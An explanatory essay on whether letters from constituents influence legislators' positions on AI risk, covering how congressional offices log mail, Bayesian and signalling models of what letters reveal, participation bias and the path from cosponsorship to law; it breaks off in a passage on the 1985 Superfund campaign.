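# Do letters from constituents change legislators' positions on AI risk?

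## How letters reach a legislator and why AI campaigners count on them

Constituents, the people who live in the area a legislator represents, can tell that legislator what they want by letter, email or phone, or in a meeting, all of which count as constituent contact. Legislators in the United States and Britain have staff who handle it, and advocacy groups of every kind try to generate more of it. Since 2023, people worried about advanced AI have used it too. Some fear misuse, such as someone using AI to help make a pathogen. Others fear extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

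AI campaigners may need only a few letters if a legislator who receives one supposes that many other constituents feel the same but have not written. They argue that legislators want to do what their constituents want, out of principle or to be re-elected, but have only a vague idea of what that is on a new subject. In polls, most Americans say they want the government to regulate AI, but few write to their legislators about it. An undecided legislator could therefore learn something new from a small number of letters, and one who comes to see AI as a local concern may make it a priority. In support, campaigners cite surveys in which congressional staff said fewer than fifty personal messages were needed, and experiments on members of two state legislatures.

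PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, makes a similar argument for meetings in its *US Lobbying Guide*. The guide points out that most people never call or write to their congressional offices, let alone visit, and promises that a meeting "can give you a massive, outsized impact". Both arguments rely on rarity, but half an hour with a member of staff is different from an email, so the promise doesn't necessarily apply to emails.

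PauseAI's sample request is for the legislator to co-sponsor a bill requiring outside evaluation of AI systems above some level of capability or, if there is no such bill, to treat AI safety as a priority. Other constituents ask for an international agreement to slow or stop the race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

The premise that few people write is correct, at least for Congress. In a survey of 1,001 American adults in the late summer of 2025, about 22% said they had contacted their member in the past year. People overstate how often they do this, and Michael Neblo, the political scientist who ran the survey, thinks the true share is nearer one in seven (Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, his testimony to a House subcommittee). That figure covers contact on every subject, so the share who wrote about AI must be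 far smaller. Neblo also argues that people stay silent mostly out of frustration. More than 40% of those who had not made contact believed that members do not care about their concerns. This helps the campaigners' case up to a point, because people who expect to be ignored may worry a great deal about AI without writing, though silence is equally consistent with never having thought about it.

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) quotes a chief of staff who said that when an office hasn't heard from people, "it may not indicate a lack of interest". The study, based on interviews with 18 senior congressional staff and a survey of 101, found that when offices don't hear from constituents, staff usually ask organised groups with a stake in the issue what they think. On AI, those groups include the companies that build it, so a campaigner's letter competes with those companies' views.

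### One email through a congressional office

When a constituent emails her member of the US House of Representatives to support a bill on AI testing, the member will probably never read the email. A House office has at most 18 full-time staff, split between Washington and the district, and the most junior of them open the mail: interns, staff assistants, and a legislative correspondent, whose main job is to draft replies. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a guide for people who organise letter-writing campaigns, describes what happens to the email next.

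A legislator's office first checks that the writer lives in the district. Most offices' web forms require a postal code, and staff discard or set aside most messages from outside the district. Petitions and bundles of postcards sometimes fail this check because they lack full addresses. If AI campaigners' keenest supporters live in a handful of technology and university cities, a thousand letters from them will reach only a few legislators.

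Next, the office enters the email into a database. The political scientist Claire Abernathy surveyed 107 House offices about this in 2013 and 2014. Her paper *Managing constituent correspondence* reports that 95% of them recorded all their letters and emails, while 79% recorded phone calls and 9% recorded Facebook messages. So an office almost certainly records the email, but in little detail. In the survey, 89% of offices tagged a message with its issue area, but only 65% noted which side the writer took. A typical entry, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, is "Pro/Con H.R. X", where H.R. marks a House bill.

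Her reasons are now only in the stored text, which somebody would have to reopen. Even the tag may mislead when the subject is AI, because an office that files everything under "technology" will group a letter about human extinction with letters about deepfakes, data centres and lost jobs. It may also group a request for compulsory testing with a request for a worldwide halt.

Congressional Institute (2007) found that House offices usually took one to two weeks to reply. If the office already has a stock text on the subject, a junior staffer matches it to the email and sends it with little further thought. If there is no stock text on AI, somebody has to work out what the member thinks. The legislative director and the chief of staff often help with the wording and almost always have to approve it, and in 42% of offices the member approves new replies too. An early letter on a neglected subject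 can therefore make an office settle on a position, or at least on a form of words, which the hundredth letter on abortion cannot do. Later letters on AI no longer have this effect, because the office can send the text it already has.

The last stage is the mail report, a summary that circulates inside the office, usually every week. About 92% of offices produce one, and it generally doesn't show individual letters. Of the offices that described their reports to Abernathy, 34% listed every issue, 49% listed only the "top" issues by volume, and 17% listed no issues. A top list commonly has three or five entries, and some offices hear about more than a hundred subjects in a week, so a handful of letters on AI would not make the list. Only nine offices said they gave a breakdown for and against. Half of the offices with a report send it to the member, and 78% send it to the chief of staff. If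 these practices were independent, about one office in twenty would regularly show its member a written count of positions for and against. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because some offices include the position in the name of the issue.

Letters can reach the legislator in other ways. In about a quarter of offices, staff attach the text of some messages to the report, choosing those that are unusual or represent a large batch. Staff also query the database before a vote or a speech. In the summer of 2017, when Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal President Obama's health-care law, one chief of staff's office sorted its calls, emails and letters by whether people wanted to keep the law, thought the repeal did not go far enough, or backed the bill. The office concluded that most constituents who had made contact opposed the bill. An office has reason to do the same for AI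 only when a bill is close to a vote, and staff can sort the letters this way only if they state a position.

LegBranch's account, based on questions to staff in 26 offices, is more discouraging. It concludes that constituent contact "rarely influences policy". Offices used it to monitor sentiment and generate replies. The junior staff who log it described much of it as ill-informed, badly timed or unrelated to the member's work. The sample is small, and these staff are not always present when the member decides, so they know more about how an office handles letters than about how letters affect the member. Still, they have little reason to pass on a message they think is worthless, and if they don't, nobody senior can assess it.

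No one adds up the counts across the House either. Ken Ward, who directs the House's digital service, told the same subcommittee as Neblo that each office analyses its own mail by hand and that a very small number of private vendors hold the records (Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*). One member lost every constituent record the office had because of a vendor's technical limitations. Ward wants a shared store of data, which AI tools could then help to sort. Without one, the House has no ready way to find out how many Americans have written to it about AI.

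### How much else is in the inbox

How much ten letters matter depends on how many other messages an office receives, and the figures for that are rough. The Congressional Institute reported that most of the House offices it interviewed handled between 1,000 and 2,000 messages a week. In Abernathy's survey some years later, the most common answer was between 1,000 and 1,500, with 42% of offices below 1,000 and 19% above 2,000. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* suggests that volumes are now much higher, but its estimate of 65,000 emails per House office in 2020 works out to 1,250 a week, not counting calls and post.

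Totals for Congress as a whole imply larger numbers. The Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* counted about 200 million messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, and attributed all of the growth to the internet. The House's share, spread evenly over 435 members, is roughly 4,800 a week each, several times what staff reported nine years later. At a December 2025 hearing recorded in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, mentioned "more than 81 million calls" a year, which would be nearly 3,000 a week for each member of the two chambers. These totals may include messages that offices throw away, and staff estimates come from memory, so neither is very reliable to the nearest thousand. A fair working assumption is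 that an office gets roughly 1,000 to 5,000 messages a week.

Most of those messages are form letters, with estimates running from two-thirds to nine-tenths. A campaign writes a form letter and many people send it with little or no change, often by typing a name and clicking a button. A personal letter is one that the constituent composed, giving his or her own reasons. Office software groups emails that share most of their text, and the House has a separate electronic channel for mail from advocacy campaigns, which may make that mail easier to discount. Staff have reason to be cautious about form letters. One chief of staff recalled answering a constituent who replied that he or she had never contacted the office, apparently having forgotten signing a form email.

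The arithmetic behind the campaigners' claim depends on whether we count all messages or only personal ones. In an office that gets 1,000 messages a week, ten letters about AI are 1% of the mail. If only 100 to 330 of those messages are personal, ten personal letters about AI are between 3% and 10% of the personal mail. That is still a small share, but a junior staffer who reads all of the personal mail would notice.

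### Smaller offices

Congress is an extreme case. A member of the House represents about 760,000 people, while a British MP represents around 100,000 and typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems with housing, benefits or visas. A letter on policy passes through fewer people on its way to an MP, so it has fewer chances to get lost, but there are also fewer staff to deal with it. The load seems to be growing. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload*, citing the Guardian, reported in November 2026 that volume at one Labour MP's office had risen since 2024, according to staff member Hollie Wickens, and that about half of the office's emails now involve AI in some form.

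The New Hampshire House of Representatives is an extreme case, with 400 members for about 1.4 million people. Each member represents about 3,500 residents and has no personal staff, so legislators open their own email. If ten residents write to their member, they make up one in 350 of the people that member represents, compared with one in 76,000 in a congressional district. A result from a small state legislature may be good evidence of how legislators react to letters they have read, but it is much weaker evidence about Congress, where most letters get no further than a junior employee.

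### What a legislator does with an opinion

The effect of a letter that gets through also depends on how the legislator sees the job. Political scientists distinguish delegates, who try to do what their constituents want, from trustees, who think voters chose them to use their own judgement. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee's position to the electors of Bristol in 1774. Legislators mix the two roles, and many act as delegates on the subjects their voters follow closely and as trustees on the rest.

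Letters are more useful to delegates than to trustees. A trustee may read them for arguments, or for warning of trouble at the next election, but won't treat the number of letters as an instruction. AI risk is difficult for both kinds of legislator. A delegate needs to know what constituents want, and most constituents have no settled opinion on, say, the threshold at which an AI system should need outside testing. A trustee will want to know whether the danger is real, and a letter from a worried parent can't settle that.

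"Letters work" can mean three different things: that someone in the office notices the letter beyond logging it, that the letter changes what the legislator believes about constituents, or that it changes what the legislator does, such as asking a question in committee, signing on to a bill or voting. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it supported the others. A member can know that forty people wrote about AI without concluding that forty thousand agree with them. A legislator who is convinced that voters are worried may still do nothing, because the party leadership objects, another bill comes first, or the legislator thinks the voters are wrong.

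## Why a few letters can be evidence of many silent people

To get from forty letters to forty thousand worried constituents, a legislator has to divide by the writing rate, the share of people holding a view who write to their legislator about it in a given period:

number of worried constituents = letters received ÷ writing rate

Forty letters in a month imply forty thousand worried people if one worried person in a thousand writes that month, but only two thousand if one in fifty does. Few legislators calculate this explicitly. But anyone who infers the concerns of silent constituents from letters, as campaigners hope (the letters-as-signals inference), assumes some writing rate, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

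### Twelve letters in one district

Suppose a US House member represents 600,000 adults, which is about typical, and doesn't know whether 5% or 30% of them are worried about AI. Assume for now that she does know how often worried people write to her about it, and that each month one in 10,000 does. If 5% are worried (30,000 people), she should expect 3 letters a month, and if 30% are (180,000 people), she should expect 18.

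Twelve letters arrive. Luck alone will make the number vary from month to month, so 12 is possible in either case, but it is much less surprising in one than in the other. If people decide to write independently of one another, the count follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events. The chance of exactly 12 letters is then 3.7% when the average is 18, and about 1 in 18,000 when the average is 3. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

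(18¹² × e⁻¹⁸) ÷ (3¹² × e⁻³) = 6¹² × e⁻¹⁵ ≈ 666

Here e is about 2.718. By Bayes' rule, the member should multiply her earlier odds by this ratio. Even if she had thought the lower figure ten times as probable as the higher one, letters from 0.002% of the adults in the district should now lead her to think the higher one about 67 times as probable.

The same arithmetic can also count against the campaigners, because a small number of letters is evidence of widespread worry only if a less worried district would have produced even fewer. Each letter multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by six, but an empty inbox would favour the lower figure by about 3.3 million to one, so it takes nine letters for the evidence to favour the higher figure. If the member started from even odds, five letters would leave her thinking the lower figure more than 400 times as probable.

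Now suppose that only 5% of the district is worried, but an advocacy group runs a campaign that raises the writing rate sixfold. The 30,000 worried people can be expected to send 18 letters, as many as 180,000 would have sent unprompted. Twelve letters are equally likely in either case, so they don't help the member tell whether 30,000 or 180,000 people are worried.

Even a small chance of a campaign weakens the evidence. If she thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a 5% district would have had such a campaign, the ratio drops from 666 to 87. If she thinks there is one chance in ten, it drops to about 10. More letters can't then raise it, because a campaign would explain 18 letters as easily as 12. This may partly explain why 22 calls had as much effect as 65 in one field experiment on state legislators.

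So the member has to know roughly what share of worried people write, and on a new subject she has little evidence of that. Neblo thinks one in seven Americans contacts Congress each year, on any subject. If people worried about AI wrote about it that often, about 1 in 84 would write each month, and 12 letters in a month would imply about 1,000 worried people. If 1 in 10,000 wrote each month, 12 letters would imply 120,000.

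The rate also depends on how easy it is for people to write and on whether anyone asks them to. Page and Ruebeck (2023), in *Reaching across the aisle*, built a form for emailing Congress about climate change into an online survey of people who believed that humans were causing it. About a quarter of the liberals used the form without further encouragement, a larger share than contact Congress about anything in a year. People who answer online surveys may be unusually willing to do what they are asked, but a campaign that gives its supporters a ready-made form does much the same thing.

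### Effort as a signal

A legislator can't see how many people stayed silent, but she can see how much effort the writers made. Giving up an evening to write about a policy is a costly signal, which is an act that shows how much someone cares because an indifferent person wouldn't make the effort. *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying, calls this idea the Pain Principle and credits it to Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics. A letter sent with one click doesn't show how much the sender cares, which is one reason offices discount form letters.

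One letter seldom decides anything, and people who stay silent live under the same law as people who write, so it isn't obvious why anyone would write. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, showed that rational, self-interested people may still take political action, and worked out what a political leader can learn when they do. In her model, people differ in how strongly they prefer one policy to another, and each has some private information relevant to the choice. The leader sees how many people act and decides whether to change the policy.

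The leader learns little from people with extreme preferences. Some act regardless of their private information because they want the change anyway. Others stay quiet because they hope to gain if the leader decides without their information; an engineer whose bonus depends on a product launch might keep a worrying test result to himself. Moderates who are nearly indifferent don't think acting is worth the effort, so the leader doesn't learn what they know either. That leaves the activist moderates, who could have supported or opposed the change but learned something that made them care enough to act. To estimate their number, the leader takes the total number of people who acted and subtracts the extremists she would expect to act anyway. She changes the policy if the estimate is above some threshold.

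"Extremist" here means only that new information would not change what the person does. A volunteer who has campaigned for years for a pause in AI development will write in favour of any bill that slows it down, so the member could have predicted that letter. Suppose the member receives 40 letters and expects about 28 from committed campaigners. That leaves 12, and if it would take 20 to change her position, she keeps it. This is a problem for organisers, because the people they can most easily recruit to write are the ones whose letters should count least. It is also a problem for congressional offices, because a staffer who logs a letter as "Pro H.R. X" has not recorded whether the writer is a regular campaigner or has never written before, and the member needs that information to subtract the letters she expected.

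Interest groups can send signals too. Political scientists used to explain public campaigns largely by the groups' own needs, such as recruiting members. Kollman (1998), in *Outside Lobbying*, interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers and gave more weight to what legislators learn from these campaigns. He distinguished an issue's popularity, or what people think about it, from its salience, or how much they care about it at a given time. Legislators usually have a fair idea of an issue's popularity but are much less sure of its salience, and so of whether anyone will remember it at the next election. A group can show that an issue is salient by getting its supporters to write, which is harder if people care little about it.

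Kollman had to treat salience as fixed before the campaign begins for the mathematics to work. In a review of *Outside Lobbying*, McKissick calls this unrealistic, as Kollman acknowledges, because lobbying may well change how much people care and is often meant to. In the example of the district where a campaign raised the writing rate sixfold, the member would receive the same 18 letters however the organisers did it. She has no new reason to act if they did it by supplying a form, but she does if they persuaded 30,000 mildly worried people to care a great deal, provided the feeling lasts until the election, even though the number of worried people is the same.

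### Whether letters can show that the writers are right

Showing a legislator that voters are worried is different from showing her that they have good reason to be. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) studies the second problem. It assumes that each citizen has a little evidence about which policy is better, and that the policymaker is free to use or ignore what she learns from petitions and protests. If each citizen's evidence is too unreliable, she can learn nothing, no matter how many informed citizens there are, even if they want nearly the same thing as she does. If the evidence is reliable enough and the citizens' aims are close enough to hers, she can learn almost everything as the number of informed citizens grows.

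Letters can stop being informative if citizens think carefully about when their own letter would matter. Suppose a legislator is sceptical of an AI testing bill but will support it if a hundred people write. A citizen's letter changes the outcome only if exactly 99 others write. But 99 letters would almost convince even the sceptical legislator, so a citizen who needs less convincing should already be convinced, even if her own evidence suggests that AI is safe. She therefore writes whatever her evidence is. If everyone reasons this way, everyone writes whether or not AI is dangerous, so a legislator who understands this ignores the letters.

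*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) models a case where signing a petition costs nothing and both sides start from even odds. Let r be the probability that one citizen's evidence points the right way. The legislator and the citizens each have a threshold, the odds of danger at which they would support the bill. If the legislator's threshold is more than (r ÷ (1 − r))² times the citizens', the letters can't convey any information. When r is 0.6, the limit is 2.25. So if citizens would support the bill at odds of one to two that AI is dangerous, and the legislator only at two to one, her threshold is four times theirs and no number of letters will help. When r is 0.75, the limit is 9 and the letters may be informative.

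On extinction risk, most constituents have no special evidence, so their r must be close to a half. A legislator therefore has good reason not to treat letters as proof that the danger is real. But each writer is an excellent source on whether she is worried, and the letters-as-signals inference requires only that.

Real people also reason less cleverly than the citizens in the model. Battaglini and his colleagues had volunteers play citizens and policymakers in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. When the two sides' aims were far apart, protests became less informative and policymakers gave them less weight, as the theory predicts. But citizens acted on their own evidence more often than the theory predicts. Overconfidence may contribute to this, because someone who overrates her own evidence will act on it and ignore what 99 other letters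 imply.

The effort of writing can also make letters more informative. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) extends Battaglini's model by making participation require effort, and by adding a varying number of activists who take part whatever they know. When the policymaker and the citizens want very different things, the required effort can make protests more informative, because people whose evidence is against the change are less willing to make the effort. The activists make it harder for the policymaker to learn from the turnout. How much the policymaker can learn depends on the difference between the numbers expected in the two cases, divided by the typical variation in the number of activists. In the district with 3 or 18 expected letters, the difference is 15. That is a clear signal if the number of activist letters typically varies by 5, but the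 signal is lost if it varies by 30 because the member can't tell how many of the messages come from a campaign or a bot.

Ekmekci and Lauermann also found that communication can collapse suddenly. When a policymaker pays little attention to letters, informed people see less point in writing, which makes the letters less informative and gives her reason to pay even less attention. With slightly more noise, informed people stop basing their decision to write on what they know.

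### When the writers are unlike everyone else

Even a member who knew the average writing rate could be wrong about her district because of participation bias: some people are much more likely to write than others. In Neblo's survey, people with college degrees were more likely to report contacting Congress. So were Democrats, at 25% compared with 19% of Republicans, but that difference could be chance. IDEA (2025), the institute that ran the survey, gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the whole sample, and the margin must be wider for each party. The gap in Page and Ruebeck's experiments is much clearer. Among people who believed that humans were causing climate change, about 25% of liberals emailed Congress when they had the chance, compared with about 8% of conservatives. Anyone who divided both groups' emails by the same writing rate would underestimate the number of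 these conservatives relative to liberals by a factor of three.

Much of the mail also seems to come from the same people year after year. Page and Ruebeck cite a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past year, and 40% in the past five years. If each year's writers were a new random sample of the population, the five-year figure would be about 73%. Some of the gap exists because people forget letters they sent four years ago.

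People also choose whom to write to. Washington Monthly (2016) describes research by the political scientists David Broockman and Timothy Ryan, who found that Americans are more likely to contact legislators from their own party. Two senators from the same state but different parties could therefore each conclude from their mail that the state agrees with them. Broockman thinks legislators can partly correct for this if they know about it and look for other opinions. They need to correct for it because they rely on their mail. The Monkey Cage's *How Constituent Contact Matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013) reports, from interviews with a random sample of more than 80 House members and senior staff, that letters, emails and calls influenced how they saw their districts.

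Participation bias affects estimates of what constituents want as well as how many are concerned. Twelve letters that all ask for a worldwide halt to AI development might be good evidence that 120,000 constituents are worried about AI, but poor evidence that 120,000 want a halt. The people who care most write first, and they may well want more drastic measures than those who stay silent.

The ratio of 666 to 1 also required people to decide independently, but organisers try to get people who write to persuade others to write too. In Page and Ruebeck's experiments, an invitation from a Democrat who had already emailed Congress raised the share of liberals who did the same by 5.8 percentage points. Democrats were also 16 percentage points more likely to send an email if doing so let them invite others.

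Suppose that letters about AI arrive only in batches of six, each from a different book club or church group that decided to write together. The member should now expect an average of half a batch if 5% of the district is worried and three batches if 30% is. If she receives two batches, the likelihood ratio is 6² × e⁻²·⁵, or about 3, so the same 12 letters that favoured the higher figure by 666 to 1 now favour it by 3 to 1. Battaglini and his colleagues similarly conclude that a policymaker should treat a group as one person if its members share what they know and then act together. They add that this person is better informed than any single member, so a group that has discussed AI seriously may deserve more weight than one letter, though less than six.

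Twelve letters from a meeting of 20 parents suggest much stronger support among those asked than 12 from a mailing list of 50,000, but the member's staff see 12 letters in either case. An organiser could tell staff how many people the campaign asked, so that they could work out what share wrote. A campaign with a poor response has an incentive to withhold that number.

Opponents of strict rules may be silent too. Hardly anyone writes to a legislator to say that they are not worried about AI, or that they want the software they use to keep improving. Suppose 120,000 people in a district want strict rules and one in 10,000 of them writes, while 240,000 people oppose the rules and one in 200,000 of them writes. The member receives 12 letters in favour and about one against, even though the district opposes the rules by two to one. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann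 1995) describes people who act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and a policymaker who learns from the abstentions as well as the actions. A member who knows that one side finds it easier to write can allow for this only if she has some idea of how much easier it is, and she probably doesn't have that for people who are content with AI as it is.

### What silence means

Some people who haven't written are worried about AI but haven't said so, and others would become worried if somebody raised the subject. Political scientists call the views of both groups latent opinion. A third group has no view and would not form one. Dividing the number of letters by the rate at which worried people write gives an estimate of how many people are already worried, but it leaves out those who might become worried later. Those people could vote against a legislator in a future election, so the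 estimate may understate how much she has at stake.

In Lohmann's model, moderates abstain because they are close to indifferent, so their silence suggests that they don't care much. Neblo disagrees, attributing most of Americans' silence to frustration. Among people who had made no contact, some thought members didn't care about their concerns, about 35% thought members would not change their minds, and more than 47% found it too difficult or time-consuming to contact an office. More than 70% of respondents were willing to engage more directly with officials on important issues.

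These answers are good evidence that silence doesn't mean people are content with Congress, but weaker evidence that any particular silent person has something to say. Telling a survey that politicians don't listen is more flattering than admitting one hasn't thought about an issue, and Neblo himself warns that people overstate how much they would take part. The questions were also about contacting Congress in general, so someone frustrated with Congress over the cost of housing could give the same answers and have no opinion about AI.

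Frustration does make silence less informative. When one worried person in 10,000 writes, a month without any letters about AI is overwhelming evidence for the 5% figure. But the rate might be only one in 200,000 if people have little faith in the process or aren't used to thinking of AI as something to write to Congress about. The member should then expect 0.15 letters a month if the lower figure is right and 0.9 if the higher one is. An empty inbox would favour the lower figure by only about two to one, and a single letter would favour the higher figure by nearly three to one. The campaigners' argument is strongest in this case, because when hardly anyone writes about a subject, a legislator can infer more from one unprompted letter than from silence.

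### Why early letters count for more

How much that one letter changes her view depends on what she already knew. If she thought the two figures equally likely, a letter that favours the higher one by about three to one raises her confidence in it from 50% to about 74%. If a good local poll had already made her 95% sure of the higher figure, the same letter raises her confidence only to about 98%.

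*Exploiting Information Power* makes the more general point that if a legislator already knows what people think, constituents have nothing to communicate. The chapter doubts that politicians often lack this knowledge, since members of Congress "work like gerbils on speed" to find out what their voters want. That probably overstates how much they know, because legislators and their staff do badly when researchers ask them to guess what constituents think. But it is reasonable for a subject that has been in the polls and the headlines for some time. News coverage also makes the mail harder to interpret. After a week of alarming stories about AI, more people will write in every district, whether or not voters there are generally worried. A member who attributes the extra letters to her own voters' convictions makes the same mistake as one who overlooks a letter-writing campaign.

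The chapter describes two situations in which constituents can still tell a legislator something new. In one, they have changed their minds and she hasn't noticed. In the other, their opinion is the same but they have started paying attention, so a legislator who could once side with a well-organised industry without losing votes would now lose some. The second is much easier to bring about, according to the chapter, because changing people's minds is so hard. It is also closer to the situation with AI in the United States, where national polls already show legislators that most people want regulation. A legislator who has read those polls learns little from a letter that only repeats that view. But she still doesn't know whether anyone in her district would vote against her over it. A letter from someone who has never written before and evidently spent an evening on it is some evidence that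 constituents might.

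## How constituent pressure turns into legislative action

Letters can change what a legislator does even if they don't change her estimate of what constituents think. She may start to worry about the next election, look into a subject she had ignored, use the letters to defend a decision she had already made, or find a story to tell in a speech. These effects occur under different conditions and leave different evidence, so anyone who wants to predict when letters about AI will work needs to know which is most common.

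### What letters do besides informing

A legislator who fears losing votes should respond most to letters when her seat is marginal, an election is near and her vote will be on the record. She should respond much less if she is retiring, or if the chamber decides by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. Letters should also affect her even after she has learned from a good local poll what voters think.

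Letters can also get a subject onto an office's agenda. A staffer who spends an afternoon drafting the office's first reply on AI may then suggest a question for a hearing. If letters work by drawing attention to the subject, the first few should have most of the effect, mainly on members who had no position. That effect may not be the one the writers wanted, since someone who reads about AI risk because of ten worried letters could decide that the danger is exaggerated. The evidence for it would therefore be more activity on AI of any kind.

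Some legislators already agree with the constituents who write to them but understandably fear that talking about human extinction will make them look eccentric. Letters give them political cover, because they can say they are responding to constituents. If letters work this way, members who disagree won't change their positions, while members who agree will change their public behaviour but not their opinions, and will probably mention the letters. This looks much like persuasion, since in both cases a member receives letters and then supports a bill. Researchers could distinguish the two only if they knew what the member thought beforehand.

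A letter may also contain a fact or a story that the legislator can use in debate. In that case one letter is enough, and its details should turn up in a speech or a question to a witness. This suits AI harms that people have already experienced. A parent whose child came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot has a story, and so does an illustrator who has lost her clients. Extinction by AI has not happened, so people who write about it have to offer an argument, their own fear, or technical knowledge if they work in the field.

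An organiser with fifty volunteers should spread them over many districts if letters mainly draw attention to an issue or supply stories, but concentrate them in a few marginal districts if letters mainly make legislators afraid of losing votes.

### Voters who aren't paying attention yet

Voters rarely know how their legislator voted on any of the hundreds of issues before Congress, so it isn't obvious why she should fear them. The usual explanation, which Clinton and Tessin (2008) describe, is that challengers, the news media and interest groups can alert voters when a representative departs from what they want.

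The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold built a theory of Congress on this idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He assumes that legislators first ask which option does more for their chances of re-election, and turn to other considerations if there is no difference. On each issue, he distinguishes attentive publics, who know what Congress is considering and have a preference, from inattentive publics, who don't. Inattentive publics still have potential preferences, which they would form if somebody drew their attention to the issue. According to *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, a legislator has to guess what those preferences would be and how likely it is that somebody will arouse them. She might ask how an opponent could use a vote against her.

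Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes, describes the legislator's full calculation. She lists every group that might care and estimates which way each one leans, how strongly, and how likely its potential preferences are to become real ones. She weights the groups by size and gives extra weight to her consistent supporters.

Suppose a legislator's district has 600,000 adults, of whom 120,000 would dislike a vote against an AI testing bill if they heard about it. If 2% of those would vote against her because of it, she would lose 2,400 votes. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will publicise her vote, her expected loss is 120 votes, which she can ignore. Then twelve letters arrive, all from members of one local group. They are nearly useless as a sample, so she doesn't change her estimate of how many people are worried. But she has learned that some constituents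 are organised enough to write and could also talk to a reporter or brief her opponent. If she now thinks the chance of publicity is 20%, her expected loss rises to 480 votes.

So a few letters can be a warning even when the member knows that the writers are not typical constituents. An organised campaign makes letters worse evidence of how many people are worried about an issue, but the campaign is itself evidence that the member could be attacked over it. Arnold calls someone who rouses inattentive voters an instigator, and his example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. A group that gets twelve people to write might be able to rouse such voters on a small scale.

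A warning about 480 lost votes matters only in a close race, and the member may have equally good reason to fear the bill's opponents. A company that opposes the bill can pay for advertisements about lost jobs or higher prices, and she knows this even if the company never writes to her.

According to Arnold, potential preferences are also more likely to become real when a policy's effects are large, come soon and fall on people whom voters know. To punish a legislator for those effects, voters must be able to trace them to something the government did, and then to the legislator's own actions. Extinction would be a large effect, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. Voters don't know anyone who has suffered from it, and if it happened there would be no later election in which to punish legislators.

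A legislator therefore has little reason to fear that voters will blame her for an AI catastrophe, but she can fear blame for her position. Arnold argues that when a policy's aim is popular, voters may treat a vote against the policy as a vote against the aim, even if the policy wouldn't work. An opponent could easily make an advertisement about her vote against something called an AI safety bill. This gives members a reason to support bills that sound popular, whether or not they would be effective.

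How easily voters would react also depends on how deep their unease about AI is. Arnold's potential preferences resemble latent opinion, a term that Zaller traces to the political scientist V. O. Key. Zaller gives hatred of taxes and fear of communism as examples of attitudes that politicians did not create and often don't try to change, even when they would like to. If unease about AI is similar, a member can't count on talking voters out of it later, though she may be able to if it is shallow.

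Party leaders can protect members from this kind of pressure by making votes harder to trace. They can negotiate behind closed doors, avoid a recorded vote, or put a controversial provision in an omnibus bill (one that combines many subjects) and block amendments. A member who votes for a thousand-page budget that also bars states from regulating AI can say she was voting for the budget.

Arnold's theory is difficult to test because legislators who correctly anticipate voters' anger will avoid provoking it. If no member ever loses a seat over AI, voters may not care about the issue, or members may have been worried enough to vote the way their constituents wanted.

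### From a persuaded member to a law

Once a member wants to help, she depends more and more on other people. In the US House, the stages are roughly these:

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The member takes a position in public | Nobody, though party leaders may object |
| Cosponsorship | She adds her name to another member's bill | Nobody, once the bill exists |
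| Hearing | A committee questions witnesses | The committee or subcommittee chair |
| Amendment | Members propose changes to the text | A majority of those voting; on the floor, also the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments to allow |
| Committee vote | The committee sends the bill to the House | The chair, who may never schedule a vote; a majority of the committee; other committees that share the subject can delay it |
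| Floor vote | The whole House votes | The Speaker and majority leader, who control the timetable; the Rules Committee; a majority of members |
| Enactment | The Senate passes the same text and the president signs it | Senate leaders; usually any 41 senators; the two chambers' negotiators; the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the veto |

Pressure on an ordinary member often ends at cosponsorship, partly because she controls only the first two stages. Cosponsoring also takes little of her time, gives her office something definite to put in its replies, and commits her to almost nothing if she expects the bill to die in committee. Most bills do, because members introduce more than six thousand in an average session, according to Cahn, who also describes committee chairs as key players. Constituents may then stop writing because they have got what they asked for. PauseAI's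 sample request, for example, asks the legislator to cosponsor a bill.

A long list of cosponsors from both parties still helps the bill's main sponsor argue for a hearing, and suggests to party leaders that a floor vote would be safe. If the committee chair won't act, 218 House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, though a member of the majority who signs one is defying her own leaders. But a letter that persuades the chair helps a bill far more than one that persuades another member to cosponsor, and most people can't usefully write to the chair because congressional offices set aside mail from outside the district.

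### The Superfund campaign of 1985

Campaigners sometimes cite the expansion of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste dumps, where letters seem to have overcome a hostile committee. In 1984 the House passed a bill to expand the programme, which the League of Conservation Voters' *Toxic Waste Cleanup* priced at $10.2 billion, but the bill died in the Senate. In June 1985 a House subcommittee voted 13 to 5 to replace a similar bill with a weaker one. According to the political scientists Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko, writing in 1987, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, then activated its network of members in more than 200 congressional districts, and after five months of continuous pressure the House passed a stronger bill by 391 to 33.

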